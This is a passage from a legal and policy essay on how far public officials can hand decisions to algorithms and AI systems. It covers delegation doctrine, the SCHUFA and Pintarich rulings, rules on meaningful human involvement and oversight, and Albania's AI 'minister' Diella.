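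One case falls between setting a condition and gathering facts. A federal board that certified pension actuaries let applicants pass either its own examination or one set by a recognised professional society. Judges accepted this as a short cut because the board supervised the process "in every respect". A ministry could use a company's software on similar terms, but it would have to know when the company changed the software.

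### Meroni and wide discretion

European judges have concentrated on what kind of power is delegated. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, charged steel firms a levy to subsidise imported scrap metal. It left much of the work to two Brussels bodies set up under Belgian private law. An Italian steelmaker, Meroni, challenged its bill, arguing among other things that these bodies had miscalculated. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the European Court of Justice considered whether, and how far, the High Authority had delegated its powers to them.

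The court held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if their use can be strictly reviewed against objective criteria that the institution has set, but may not delegate a discretion wide enough to let an outside body make economic policy. The court reasoned that delegating such a discretion "replaces the choices of the delegator by the choices of the delegate" (quoted in Patrin 2021), and so transfers responsibility as well. For example, if the High Authority fixes a charge per tonne, a court can check whether an outside body calculated the total correctly, but it has no standard for reviewing a charge that the body was free to choose.

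The doctrine also requires the institution to supervise the outsider, and the institution cannot delegate powers it does not have. Patrin (2021), in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, calls the ruling one of the most controversial in EU law, though it has set the conditions for delegation for more than sixty years. Repasi (2014), in *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM*, explains that many lawyers concluded from the ruling that EU agencies could have no discretion at all.

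The court loosened the doctrine in 2014, in a case about short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. After the financial crisis, the EU had let its markets agency, ESMA, restrict the practice in emergencies. According to Stanley's *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, ESMA can do so only if there is a threat to the orderly working of markets or to financial stability, and national authorities have failed to deal with it or are unable to. Britain argued that this still left ESMA too much discretion.

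The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in its *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), upholding the power because conditions and criteria limited ESMA's discretion. Deciding whether a market is under threat takes judgement, so an agency may now exercise some, within limits that legislation sets and courts can enforce. Van Rijsbergen and Scholten (2014), in *The ESMA-Short Selling Case*, regard the result as a new doctrine built on what remained of Meroni. A software company gains less from the change than a public agency does, because EU legislation created ESMA and defined its duties, while the bodies in Meroni, like most AI suppliers, were governed by private law.

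### Whether software can be a delegate

Coglianese and Lehr are the best-known defenders of machine learning under American delegation law. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), they conclude that "cyberdelegation", a term they take from the judge and legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for handing official power to software, poses no substantial legal problem. When Congress gives an agency power, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and courts have accepted a principle as loose as acting in the public interest. A machine-learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise, which is far more precise than that principle.

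A more awkward precedent comes from 1936, when the Supreme Court called the grant of lawmaking power to private parties "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Coglianese and Lehr argue that this objection does not extend to algorithms, even though a machine might seem further removed from government than a private party. They say delegation to private parties is objectionable because those parties pursue their own interests, whereas an algorithm has no interests and optimises whatever officials tell it to. Officials can also reject its output or switch it off.

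They also compare algorithms with measuring instruments. Food inspectors delegate nothing to the thermometer they use to check that fish is kept cold enough. The FCC used audience measurements from a private company, Arbitron, in its rules on who could own radio stations. Another appeals court found no improper delegation because the FCC still decided what served the public interest.

The comparison suits a model that estimates how much solvent a chemical works releases. It is less convincing for a model that recommends closing the works, because that model must also weigh the risk against the jobs. Coglianese and Lehr could answer that officials have already set that trade-off in the objective function, so the machine only calculates. But their argument depends on authorised officials specifying the objective. That is realistic for a system that an agency designs for a single task. A ministry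 that buys a general-purpose language model writes its instructions in ordinary words, and the developer has already trained the model to favour some kinds of answer. If the ministry tells the model to "balance public health against employment", the training determines much of the balance.

They are also too confident that humans keep ultimate control as long as a human official must sign or approve a rule. The D.C. Circuit's remarks on rubber-stamping suggest otherwise. Part of their argument about statutes is also outdated, because they expected courts to defer to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Their comparison with thermometers does not depend on that deference. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) went further and argued that responsible use of algorithms might improve democratic accountability.

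The European lawyer Herwig Hofmann (2024) wants the law to settle more before an official starts using the system. His *Assessing Cyber Delegation in European Union Public Law* uses "cyber delegation" for the grant of powers that officials will exercise with the help of automated systems. Applying Meroni, he argues that legislation must fix the essential elements of a decision and may not leave an AI tool to balance basic values. Software can work much like an administrative rule, since it turns a statute's general words into tests for particular cases. But nobody can ask the EU's courts to annul code, so people can challenge it only through the decisions officials make with it.

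Hofmann's evidence suggests that a public agency may be unable to fully supervise a system built by contractors. The EU agency eu-LISA, which runs large databases for border control, hired private contractors to build a system that matches fingerprints and faces. The agency must check the system's performance at least monthly, so it can find out how often the system makes mistakes. But according to research that Hofmann cites, it will not have access to the data that the contractors use to train the algorithms. It therefore cannot check those data for bias, and may be unable to find out why the mistakes happen.

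Hofmann also discusses a 2022 ruling on the screening of air passengers. The Court of Justice held that the EU's rules did not allow self-learning systems to change their assessment criteria, or the weight of each, without human intervention or review. Hofmann thinks the ruling excludes systems whose workings people cannot review, but does not ban machine learning.

Irina Carnat's *Automation as Delegation of Power* examines what judges do with the output of generative AI, and notes that judges in Colombia, Mexico, Peru and India have already used ChatGPT in their work. Judges cannot formally delegate their power to decide, but Carnat argues that they do so in fact if they become "mere validators of algorithmic recommendations". It matters whether judges reach their own view before using AI. Carnat cites a study of judges in Shenzhen, China, who reached an initial decision, had a language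 model write the reasoning, and then revised the text. A fluent justification might still make such judges less likely to reconsider.

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea of influence. Its rules for high-risk systems, due to apply from December 2027, cover AI that helps courts interpret facts and law, but exempt some systems that do not "materially" influence the outcome. Carnat objects that suppliers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption, though regulators can later overrule them. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because they have no single intended purpose. If a court uses one in a way that makes it high-risk, a supplier's legal duties can pass to the user. Carnat thinks the justice ministry would have to take on these duties, since no individual judge could meet them.

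These writers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Coglianese and Lehr show that using an algorithm is not in itself a delegation, and neither Hofmann nor Carnat refutes this. Carnat's argument also needs a limit, because law clerks influence judgments every day without becoming judges. The writers disagree mainly about how much control officials keep once they have bought a system. Coglianese and Lehr assume that officials choose the objective and can override the result. Hofmann doubts that officials can supervise a system they do not understand, and Carnat doubts that they will override its results. These doubts are better founded for a general-purpose model from a private supplier, because nobody in the ministry has specified an objective in the sense that Coglianese and Lehr require.

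### A company changes a default

Suppose a ministry uses a company's language model to help decide 400 licence renewals a year. It has told the model to weigh health risks against jobs, but not how much weight to give each. The model recommends 60 refusals. The company then makes the model more cautious about health, because customers in other fields complained that it understated medical dangers. When officials run the same 400 files through the new version, it recommends 100 refusals. The recommendation has changed in 60 files, since 50 firms that would have kept their licences now face refusal and 10 that faced refusal would now keep them.

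The company has gained no legal power. It cannot refuse a licence, and the minister can reject all 100 recommendations. The company may not even know that the ministry uses its model for this purpose.

Whether it has gained control in practice depends on how officials decide those 60 files. The ministry could test this by giving them to two separate teams, one with the old recommendations and one with the new. If the teams reach the same decision in 55 of the 60, the default has made little difference. If they reach opposite decisions in 55, each following its own version, the update has determined nearly all the decisions. Two careful teams would disagree about some files anyway, so both teams should also decide a sample without any recommendation.

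If officials do follow whichever version they see, the arrangement is delegation in practice, even though the company never sought it. It would be worse if the company knew about the ministry and also sold its services to chemical manufacturers. The company could then adjust the default to suit them, introducing the self-interest that Coglianese and Lehr thought algorithms lacked. Researchers have run a randomised trial to measure how far an AI agent's assigned preference sways experts.

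Under the American test, the ministry could not defend the arrangement as fact-gathering, because the update changed how the model weighs the facts. It would have to show that it took advice and made the final decision itself. If its policy were always to follow the model, it would also risk acting under dictation, as in Lavender. Under Meroni, the problem began before the update, when the ministry asked the model to strike a balance without setting criteria. The ministry could instead specify what level of cancer risk normally justifies refusal and which facts might justify an exception. Less would then depend on the model's default, and a reviewer could compare each recommendation with the ministry's own standard.

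The ministry can also use its contract to require the company to keep the old version running, give notice of changes and let officials test a new version on old files before they adopt it. If the minister then reads the 60 changed cases and prefers the more cautious version, the minister has made the choice and can defend it in parliament. Without such a test, the minister might not know that anything had changed, yet a firm that lost its licence could question only the minister because it would have no contract with the company.

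Keeping the old version solves only part of the problem, because the original 60 recommendations for refusal also depended on a balance between health and jobs that the ministry had not chosen. Officials had nothing to compare that balance with until the company changed it.

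## When a machine's output is itself the decision

Under delegation law, the software company in that example is only an adviser as long as officials make the final decisions. Data-protection law focuses on the person affected by the decision, and can treat an adviser's output as a decision even when someone else formally issues the final one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did this in a December 2023 case about credit scores. In 2018, Australian judges held that no one had made a decision when a computer generated a letter that looked like one.

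### The score and the lender

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, governs the use of information about identifiable people. Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the EU reads this as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An organisation can make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises them and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

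Having an employee make the final decision may not exempt a lender from these rules. SCHUFA, a private German company, supplies lenders with scores that predict whether people will repay their loans. It assumes that each person will behave like others with similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret, citing business confidentiality. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

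Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU ruled that it could in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22.

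The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. They applied "solely automated" to the production of the score, which involved no human, rather than to the refusal of the loan, which might have. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score by itself significantly affected OQ.

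The judges worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, OQ could not ask SCHUFA for the logic behind it, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. She could ask the lender, but lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The CJEU closed the gap by placing the legal duties on SCHUFA, which could explain the score.

On the four questions, the lender had the power to refuse the loan, SCHUFA's formula usually determined the outcome, and the lender could have departed from it but hardly ever would have. The judges inferred this from how banks generally behave, without asking whether an employee had read OQ's file. The ruling therefore helps answer the argument that a person made the decision because a person signed it.

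But a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is not necessarily relying on the score, because its staff might refuse the same people after reading their payslips. The Wiesbaden court had already assumed in its question that the lender drew strongly on the score, so the CJEU didn't explain how to measure reliance or how much of it is enough. Under the ruling, the same score could be a decision when one bank follows it and advice when another treats it as one item among ten, so the duties of the company that produces the scores depend on conduct it may not be able to see.

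Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a public body two weeks later. The country's employment service had developed an algorithm that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups, which affected the help they would get. Counsellors could change a person's group, and a lower court had found that this kept the system outside Article 22. The higher court disagreed and sent the case back, because the counsellors' formal power to make the final decision did not show how much the algorithm's estimate determined what they decided.

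In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on how much a credit-scoring company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of a credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles used, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. A company can explain a scorecard with 20 weighted factors fairly easily, but explaining a language model's output is much harder because even the developer may not know why the model produced a particular recommendation.

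### A letter that nobody read

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of Australian tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office told him that he owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, and the request went to an officer named Celantano, who spoke to both men in early December. Celantano noted that Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest, but the trial judge accepted that Pintarich could have understood that paying a lump sum would end the matter.

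On 8 December Celantano entered some details into a template, and a computer system generated a letter and sent it from another location under a deputy commissioner's name. The letter stated that the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and that this "payout figure" included an estimate of the interest. The figure was about $318,000 less than the November balance. Celantano had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He also wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel more than $75,000. Pintarich gave the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later called the letter an error and eventually cancelled only a very small part of the interest.

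Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to cancel the interest, in December 2014, and could not use it again. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But two of them, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as some outward expression of it. Neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest, so no decision to cancel it had been made.

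AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains that the majority took this test from an earlier case. In that case, a refugee tribunal member had signed a decision on the same day that the applicant's adviser sent in more arguments. The judges had to work out when the decision became final, and nobody doubted that the member had thought about it. The majority in Pintarich acknowledged the difference but saw no reason to use another test.

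Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process, but thought this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", since departments already relied on automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, but Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest and was doing his job. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, signs it without checking it, and would not be allowed to disown it later because it contained a mistake.

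The outcome is easier to defend than the majority's rule. Nobody had considered whether Pintarich deserved to have his interest cancelled, and it would be strange if one stray sentence in a template could write off $318,000 of public money. But Kerr pointed out that the tax office could have argued that it had made an invalid decision by mistake and could therefore decide again. The office chose not to. Kerr's approach would still let agencies correct errors, but they would have to justify the correction instead of claiming that they had never made a decision.

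The majority's rule also favours the agency in a way that the Australian visa ruling did not. The minister's lack of thought helped Carrascalao and Taulahi, who wanted the court to set his decisions aside, whereas a similar lack of thought hurt Pintarich, who wanted to keep a decision in his favour. If a department's AI system sent 10,000 letters that no official had read, the department could disown the generous ones. Someone who received a refusal could also argue that no decision had been made, but would gain only the right to wait for one.

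Moshinsky and Derrington accepted that people might see their ruling as unfair, but thought the situation was unlikely to arise often. Kerr doubted this because automated and human work were becoming harder to separate, and his doubt is more convincing now that officials draft letters with language models. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, as Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich* reports, so the majority's view stands.

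The two courts differed largely because they were answering different legal questions. The CJEU was interpreting a rule that protects people from decisions in which no human takes part. If the definition of a decision required human thought, a fully automated refusal would not be one, and the rule would protect nobody. The Australian judges had to decide whether an official had used a power that a statute gave to officials. Neither ruling lets a machine hold that power. In both cases, a person had relied on, or suffered from, an output that no official had properly examined.

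### Statutes that let a computer decide

A legislature can avoid the problem in Pintarich by making a computer's output count as an official's decision. Kerr mentioned Australia's law on registering business names, under which a computer program can make decisions for the agency that keeps the register. Section 495A of the Migration Act goes further. It lets the minister arrange for computer programs, under the minister's control, to make decisions under designated parts of migration law, and treats those decisions as the minister's own.

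This is a legal fiction similar to the Carltona principle, with a program in the official's place. Nobody has to reach a conclusion about the individual case. The minister cannot escape responsibility by blaming the program, because in law the decision is the minister's own. The next section of the Act lets the minister replace a program's decision if the program was malfunctioning, but only with one more favourable to the applicant, a rule that would have left Pintarich much better off.

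The wording of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 is closer to Carltona. Under section 2, a benefit decision may be made by an officer acting under the secretary of state's authority, or by a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section therefore requires a responsible officer, but that officer need not know anything about the claim. This is sensible for a benefit that depends on a claimant's age and contributions, because having an officer check the arithmetic each time would add little.

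Unlike either section, German law keeps computers from making decisions that require judgement. Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure law, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated administrative act only if legislation permits it for that kind of case and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement in applying a vague legal term. Under this rule, a computer could calculate the fee for a chemical works' licence but could not decide whether the works' benefits justified the risk to its neighbours.

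The German approach best fits the distinction between a toxicologist's report and a recommendation to refuse the licence. It also resembles the approach European judges took in Meroni, where a court could check a calculation but had no standard for reviewing a free choice. Its drawback is that officials may describe a hard question as a calculation in order to automate it. If a ministry defines "unacceptable risk" as a score above 70, no discretion remains in the individual case, but the ministry exercised a great deal of discretion in choosing the number. At least it made that choice once and in the open, where a court or parliament can examine it.

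Statutes of this kind establish who holds the power and who is accountable for its use, but they do not make the outcomes fair or accurate. They also depend on the legislature having considered the particular power. A minister who simply starts following a model's recommendations has no such statutory authority.

### Meaningful human involvement

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. British courts may take SCHUFA into account but do not have to follow it. On 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling, which means using automated processing to evaluate a person. The phrase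 "no meaningful human involvement" also appears in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the provisions of the Data Protection Act that cover law enforcement.

Parliament also changed the consequences of failing the test. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now generally make significant decisions by machine alone, but it must give people information about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter conditions apply if it uses sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

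In a March 2026 report on recruitment, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained how it interprets the new test. Most employers it spoke to thought their software only supported decisions, because a manager chose which candidates went forward. The report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* rejects this view for many of the candidates. The ICO's test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence to alter it", or simply applies the machine's result.

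In the ICO's example, a tool marks each job candidate red, amber or green. The manager can see everyone's answers and is trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, although the manager clicked the button each time. The green candidates had meaningful human involvement from the same manager in the same process.

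This is a better test than counting how often the manager overrules the software, because it depends on what happened to each person. It also excludes involvement in designing the tool. An employer's specialists may have spent months choosing the weights, but they did so before anyone applied, so they could not have changed the outcome for a particular candidate. This gives little support to Coglianese and Lehr's argument that officials stay in control by setting a system's objective.

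The British test can still produce a different result from SCHUFA, because it depends on what the reviewer does rather than on how much the output determines the result. Suppose a caseworker reads every file carefully for 20 minutes, can reject the system's score and has done so twice this year, but gives the score more weight than anything else. The caseworker is meaningfully involved on the ICO's reading, but a court applying SCHUFA might still find that the caseworker "draws strongly" on the score, and treat the score as a decision. An office-holder who thinks hard about a system's output and still defers to it could be in the same position.

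The regulator's detailed guidance is still a draft. ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May. The *ADM impact assessment* (ICO, 2026) reported evidence that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently. On 13 November the regulator, by then under a new body called the Information Commission, still listed the guidance as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026). A statutory code on AI and automated decisions will follow. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that answers to a call for evidence on AI agents will help to shape the code. The code will matter more than the present draft because the regulator takes statutory codes into account when it enforces the law.

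A minister's decision could meet the data-protection test and still be unlawful. The test is whether some competent person took a real part in the decision, but public law may require a particular person to take it. A junior caseworker's careful consideration of Gerry Adams's detention would have been ample human involvement, but the order would still have been invalid because the secretary of state had not considered it.

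### People who only appear to decide

The manager who clicks through the red candidates creates a further problem, because a rejected candidate may believe that a person read the application. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, argue that it matters whether a human appears to be involved as well as whether one is. They sort systems by both questions:

| | A human has real influence | A human has no real influence |
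|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| **No human appears to be involved** | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is a feature that imitates an older design, such as a camera-shutter sound on a phone. In skeuomorphic humanity, a machine has full control, but people generally think a human is exercising judgement. Faux automation is the reverse, as when a remote human drives a delivery robot that looks self-directed.

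The tax office's letter to Pintarich fits the idea of skeuomorphic humanity quite well. It thanked him for his promise, used the word "we" and carried a deputy commissioner's name, but no human had formed the conclusion it expressed. A ministerial refusal that reproduces an AI system's recommendation, signed unread, would fit it better. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that such arrangements deprive people of a meaningful chance to contest decisions. Someone who thinks a minister weighed the case will attack the minister's reasons, when the better argument may be that there were none. They also argue that these arrangements harm democracy, because voters cannot debate whether to automate a kind of decision if they believe people still make it.

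Government bodies have a reason to keep up the appearance of human involvement, because many people dislike dealing with machines. EU guidelines quoted in the paper say that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". They require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Human involvement comes in degrees, as the paper concedes, although the table shows it as either present or absent. Most ministers who use AI will fall somewhere between the two columns.

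### The oversight duty in the AI Act

The GDPR and its British counterpart apply when an organisation uses a system to decide about someone. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies earlier, requiring suppliers of high-risk AI to design it so that humans can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

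These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, including asylum, policing and access to public benefits. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028.

Article 14 mostly concerns whether a person can depart from the machine's output. Whether they do so depends on their habits, workload and incentives, which a supplier cannot design for a ministry. For example, a stop button is of little use to an official with 90 files to finish by five o'clock. Experiments on whether reviewers correct machines are therefore better evidence of whether officials will do so than a system's technical documents.

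### From individual cases to policy

The SCHUFA ruling concerned one woman's loan application, and it does not extend to most ministerial decisions that affect everybody. Suppose a minister asks an AI system what the national limit on solvent emissions from chemical works should be, and adopts its figure unchanged. The limit will affect thousands of workers and neighbours, but the system has not processed personal data about any of them. They have no claim under Article 22, because the GDPR covers only personal data and the article protects a data subject from a decision "concerning him or her". A company that has to close its works because of the limit has no claim either, since companies are not data subjects.

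A single scheme can include decisions both inside and outside Article 22. If a minister adopts a formula for choosing which benefit claimants to investigate, the choice of formula is policy and lies outside the article. Each use of the formula to select a claimant may fall within it, if the effect on the claimant is significant enough. Article 22 does not cover the flood-defence ranking because towns have no data-protection rights, although the 370 towns whose applications never reached the minister were in much the same position as the red candidates.

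The reasoning in SCHUFA could apply more widely than the rule. The judges refused to let an organisation avoid its duties by dividing a decision into a preparatory step and a formal one. A judge reviewing the solvent limit could apply the same reasoning and ask where the figure actually came from. There would also be a similar gap in protection if the minister could not explain the figure and the supplier refused to disclose how its system worked.

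However, "draws strongly" is open to a serious objection as a general test for policy. Finance ministers draw very strongly on official growth forecasts, but the forecasters don't set the budget. The minister uses a forecast to estimate how much money there is likely to be, and still has to choose between hospitals and tax cuts. The test would work for policy only if a court also asked whether the output had settled the value judgement. A single recommended limit would settle it, whereas a table of cancer risks at ten different limits would leave the choice to the minister.

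Ministers also answer for policy in ways that a credit agency does not. Parliament can question them and voters can remove them, so the gap is smaller than the one OQ faced. But those checks work best when people know there is something to ask about, and people can't tell from a limit published under the minister's name that a model chose it.

The requirement in Pintarich is not limited to decisions about data subjects, so a court could apply it to any statutory decision. A minister would rarely fail it, because someone who reads the figure and signs the regulation has reached a conclusion, however quickly. A manufacturer that objected to the solvent limit would have to rely on the older argument from Lavender, that the minister had let another's view determine the decision. It would have no right under the GDPR to an account of the model's logic, so it would depend on whatever the court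 required the minister to disclose.

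## AI systems given a place in government: Albania, the UAE and Kazakhstan

In September 2025, Albania's government gave a minister's title to Diella, an AI system that until then had helped people find documents on a government website, and announced that it would decide public tenders. Three months earlier, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had promised an AI system an advisory seat in its cabinet, and in October 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund reported giving one a vote on its board. These roles were made public, whereas a model's role can be hidden when it chooses the figures in a regulation issued under a minister's name.

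### From chatbot to minister

Albania's National Agency for Information Society, which runs the state's digital services, launched Diella in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal where people request official documents. The agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*) and wrote the workflows that govern how it handles requests. The first version answered in text. A later one had a voice and an animated figure in traditional dress, both modelled on an Albanian actress.

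According to official figures, Diella had helped to issue 36,600 digital documents by September. Its part was modest, because it guided people to the right service and the portal's existing software produced the documents.

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as the first member of his government who was not physically present. He said Diella would make all decisions on public tenders, the competitions in which firms bid for government contracts, and that this would make them "100-percent corruption-free" (Dawn, 2025). If Rama had carried this out, it would have been full delegation, because Diella would have chosen the winners instead of recommending them.

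The legal documents were much more limited. Albania's president appoints the prime minister and the cabinet by decree, and two decrees, of 12 and 15 September, mention Diella. JavaNews' *Nuk është funksionar, por platformë AI* (2026) gives the disputed wording. In translation, the prime minister also exercises the responsibilities for "the setting up and functioning of the virtual minister of Artificial Intelligence, 'Diella'".

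This wording gives Rama a task but doesn't give Diella any power. It doesn't mention tenders or specify what the virtual minister would do once created. According to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the president's office read it similarly, explaining that the article on Diella assigned the prime minister a specific function and that the president had appointed only the prime minister that day. The government's website nevertheless gave Diella a page among the ministers.

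A week after the announcement, Rama showed parliament a video in which Diella defended its appointment. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes its argument that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Opposition members protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate on the new cabinet. All 82 Socialist members who voted approved the government.

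The argument about flesh and blood is weak. Constitutions rarely state that ministers must be human because their drafters had no reason to consider anything else, and the duties they give ministers, such as answering questions in parliament, require someone who can be held accountable. Rama's handling of the session also counts against the argument, since a minister would not have needed to use his speaking time. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that he gave Diella the floor during his own time on the ground that the decree made Diella part of his responsibilities.

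### What Diella has decided

There is no public sign that Diella has decided a tender. A month after the appointment, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) described it as still a smiling avatar on the portal that greeted users with simple answers. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, later set a target of autumn "next year" for bringing AI into public procurement, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. The announcement is undated, so she may have meant 2026 or 2027, but AI was not yet part of the process when she spoke.

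The clearest evidence comes from Rama himself. In November 2026, 14 months after Diella received its title, he told officials that the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system, and that Diella "is being prepared" to work in it. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join it there. Since the system had not yet been built, it cannot have awarded any contracts. Rama's speech doesn't rule out that officials used Diella or another chatbot informally to draft tender papers, but this would be ordinary help with preparation and would not depend on a ministerial title.

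Diella's known work as a minister has been mostly ceremonial. In August 2026, when the education minister appeared, Rama publicly asked Diella what it thought of its colleagues. It praised the minister as a colleague with valuable experience in public service (Dervishi, 2026, *Çfarë mendon Diella për kolegët?*). In November, it introduced the new procurement model by video message.

The decrees give Diella's outputs no legal effect. The outputs of programs covered by Australia's migration law do have legal effect, although those programs have no title or avatar.

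### Human decisions under Diella's supervision

In a November speech, Rama described what Diella is meant to do next. The government had moved its ministries' purchasing into one body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, and on 17 November it presented the procurement model that this body will use. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* summarises Rama as saying that technology will support every stage of the process while humans continue to make the decisions. This was a large retreat from the promise that Diella would make all the decisions.

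In the same speech, however, Rama said that the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings, and the methods for examining and evaluating bids would all be "under Diella's supervision". He added that Diella was being prepared to offer solutions "with intelligent algorithms" for every stage.

Officials settle most of a tender at those stages. Suppose a health ministry wants 50 ambulances and six manufacturers could supply them. The specification requires delivery within 90 days, which excludes three firms with long order books. The price ceiling is €4 million, and a fourth firm cannot build 50 ambulances for that, so only two firms remain before anyone opens a bid.

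A small difference in scoring can then decide the evaluation. Suppose price counts for 60 points and quality for 40, and the lowest bid gets all 60. Firm A bids €3.6 million and gets 60 points. Firm B bids €3.8 million and gets 56.8 (60 × 3.6 ÷ 3.8). If the quality scores are 32 for A and 36 for B, B wins by 92.8 points to 92. With one quality point fewer, B would lose. An official who receives the final table and signs the award to B has made a human decision by the standard of the government's summary. But the outcome depended on judgements about the delivery time, the ceiling and a single quality point, and if Diella made all of them, the signature would be de facto delegation.

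"Supervision" might mean something more modest, with officials still writing the specifications and Diella checking them. It could warn, for example, that only one manufacturer in Europe could meet a requirement. Writing specifications to suit a favoured firm is a familiar way of rigging a tender, and the warning would help an honest official notice the problem. This would be quite useful advice, but still advice, because the official could decide that the requirement was justified and keep it.

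The remark about offering solutions for every stage suggests a larger role than checking, though Rama may simply have been promoting the project. The rules of the new system will matter more than his wording. If an official can publish a tender over Diella's objection by recording a one-sentence explanation, the official still decides. If the software blocks publication until Diella approves, Diella has a veto much like the one the British minister of agriculture held over gravel pits. An intermediate arrangement would let officials overrule Diella but send each refusal to an anti-corruption inspector. This would resemble the Roman Senate's advice, since few officials would refuse often.

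The two promises also have conflicting aims. In 2025, Rama argued for Diella on the grounds that an algorithm, unlike officials, cannot be bribed, so the benefit depended on taking decisions away from officials. Leaving decisions with officials protects accountability, but it also keeps the people the reform was supposed to bypass. The government can partly meet both aims, but it cannot remove humans from tender decisions to make them completely free of corruption and still assure bidders that a human decides.

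Part of the plan avoids this conflict. Diella is to assemble a virtual file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates before they bid. Whether a company has paid its taxes is a matter of fact, and the company can dispute the register if it is wrong. Automating such checks removes an opportunity for bribes without changing who chooses the supplier.

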